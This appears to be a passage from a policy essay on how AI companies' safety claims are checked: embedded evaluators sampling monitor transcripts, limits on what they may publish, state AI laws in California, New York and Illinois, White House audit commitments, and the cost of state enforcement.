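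Embedded evaluators can read only a tiny fraction of a company's transcripts. Six people reading full time for a year could get through about 170 million tokens, or 85 transcripts of two million tokens each, while Anthropic's monitors process at least 50 million transcripts a week. But an outsider has to accept the transcripts and test results that a company selects, whereas an embedded evaluator may be able to draw a random sample, ask an engineer why a monitor was off, or look for a test that the company ran and left out of the system card. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, six people could read a random sample of 300 in about nine weeks, and that sample would probably include at least one example of any problem that affects one transcript in 100.

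The restrictions on publishing could matter more than they seem to. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so if evaluators found a fault in the first model and agreed to wait three months before publishing, customers would already have switched to the next model. Redactions are harder to judge because readers cannot see what is missing. It would help if evaluators could always state publicly that a redaction had changed the impression their report gives.

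METR's staff also have less independence and power than bank examiners. In the United States, bank examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order it to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic with the company's consent and can only report what they find. They may still influence the company considerably, since an unfavourable report from people with full access would be embarrassing. But evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, as METR and Redwood's investigators admitted about their own report on OpenAI.

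### What the law requires, and who reads it

Governments are starting to require some of this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) describes what six companies have promised the White House.

| Rule | Reports | Independent audit |
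|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |
| White House commitments of September 2026 (voluntary) | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

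Under the White House timetable, companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Congress has not passed a general audit requirement, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports one.

A law can require AI companies to publish information without assigning anyone to read it. California's law sends incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York comes closer to assigning a professional reader. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the state's law in December 2025, she promised an office within the Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and publish a report every year. Illinois will have auditors to do the reading, but they will work for the companies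 they audit. Some Los Angeles restaurant inspectors skewed their scores when a grade was at stake, even though they did not work for the restaurants.

So far, enforcement has depended on outsiders raising complaints. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, much as American websites have to follow their privacy policies. On 14 September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law with its latest releases. The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can easily notice a missing document by comparing what a company promised with what is on its website, but they could not have noticed a false number in a document that had been published.

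A state could also afford to patrol. If an expert official costs $200,000 a year, the 13 days needed to read three companies' cards would cost about $10,000, and the 130 days needed to question ten results from each would cost about $100,000. New York's fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. It would be harder to hire someone who understands the tests and to give that person the right to see the evidence behind them.
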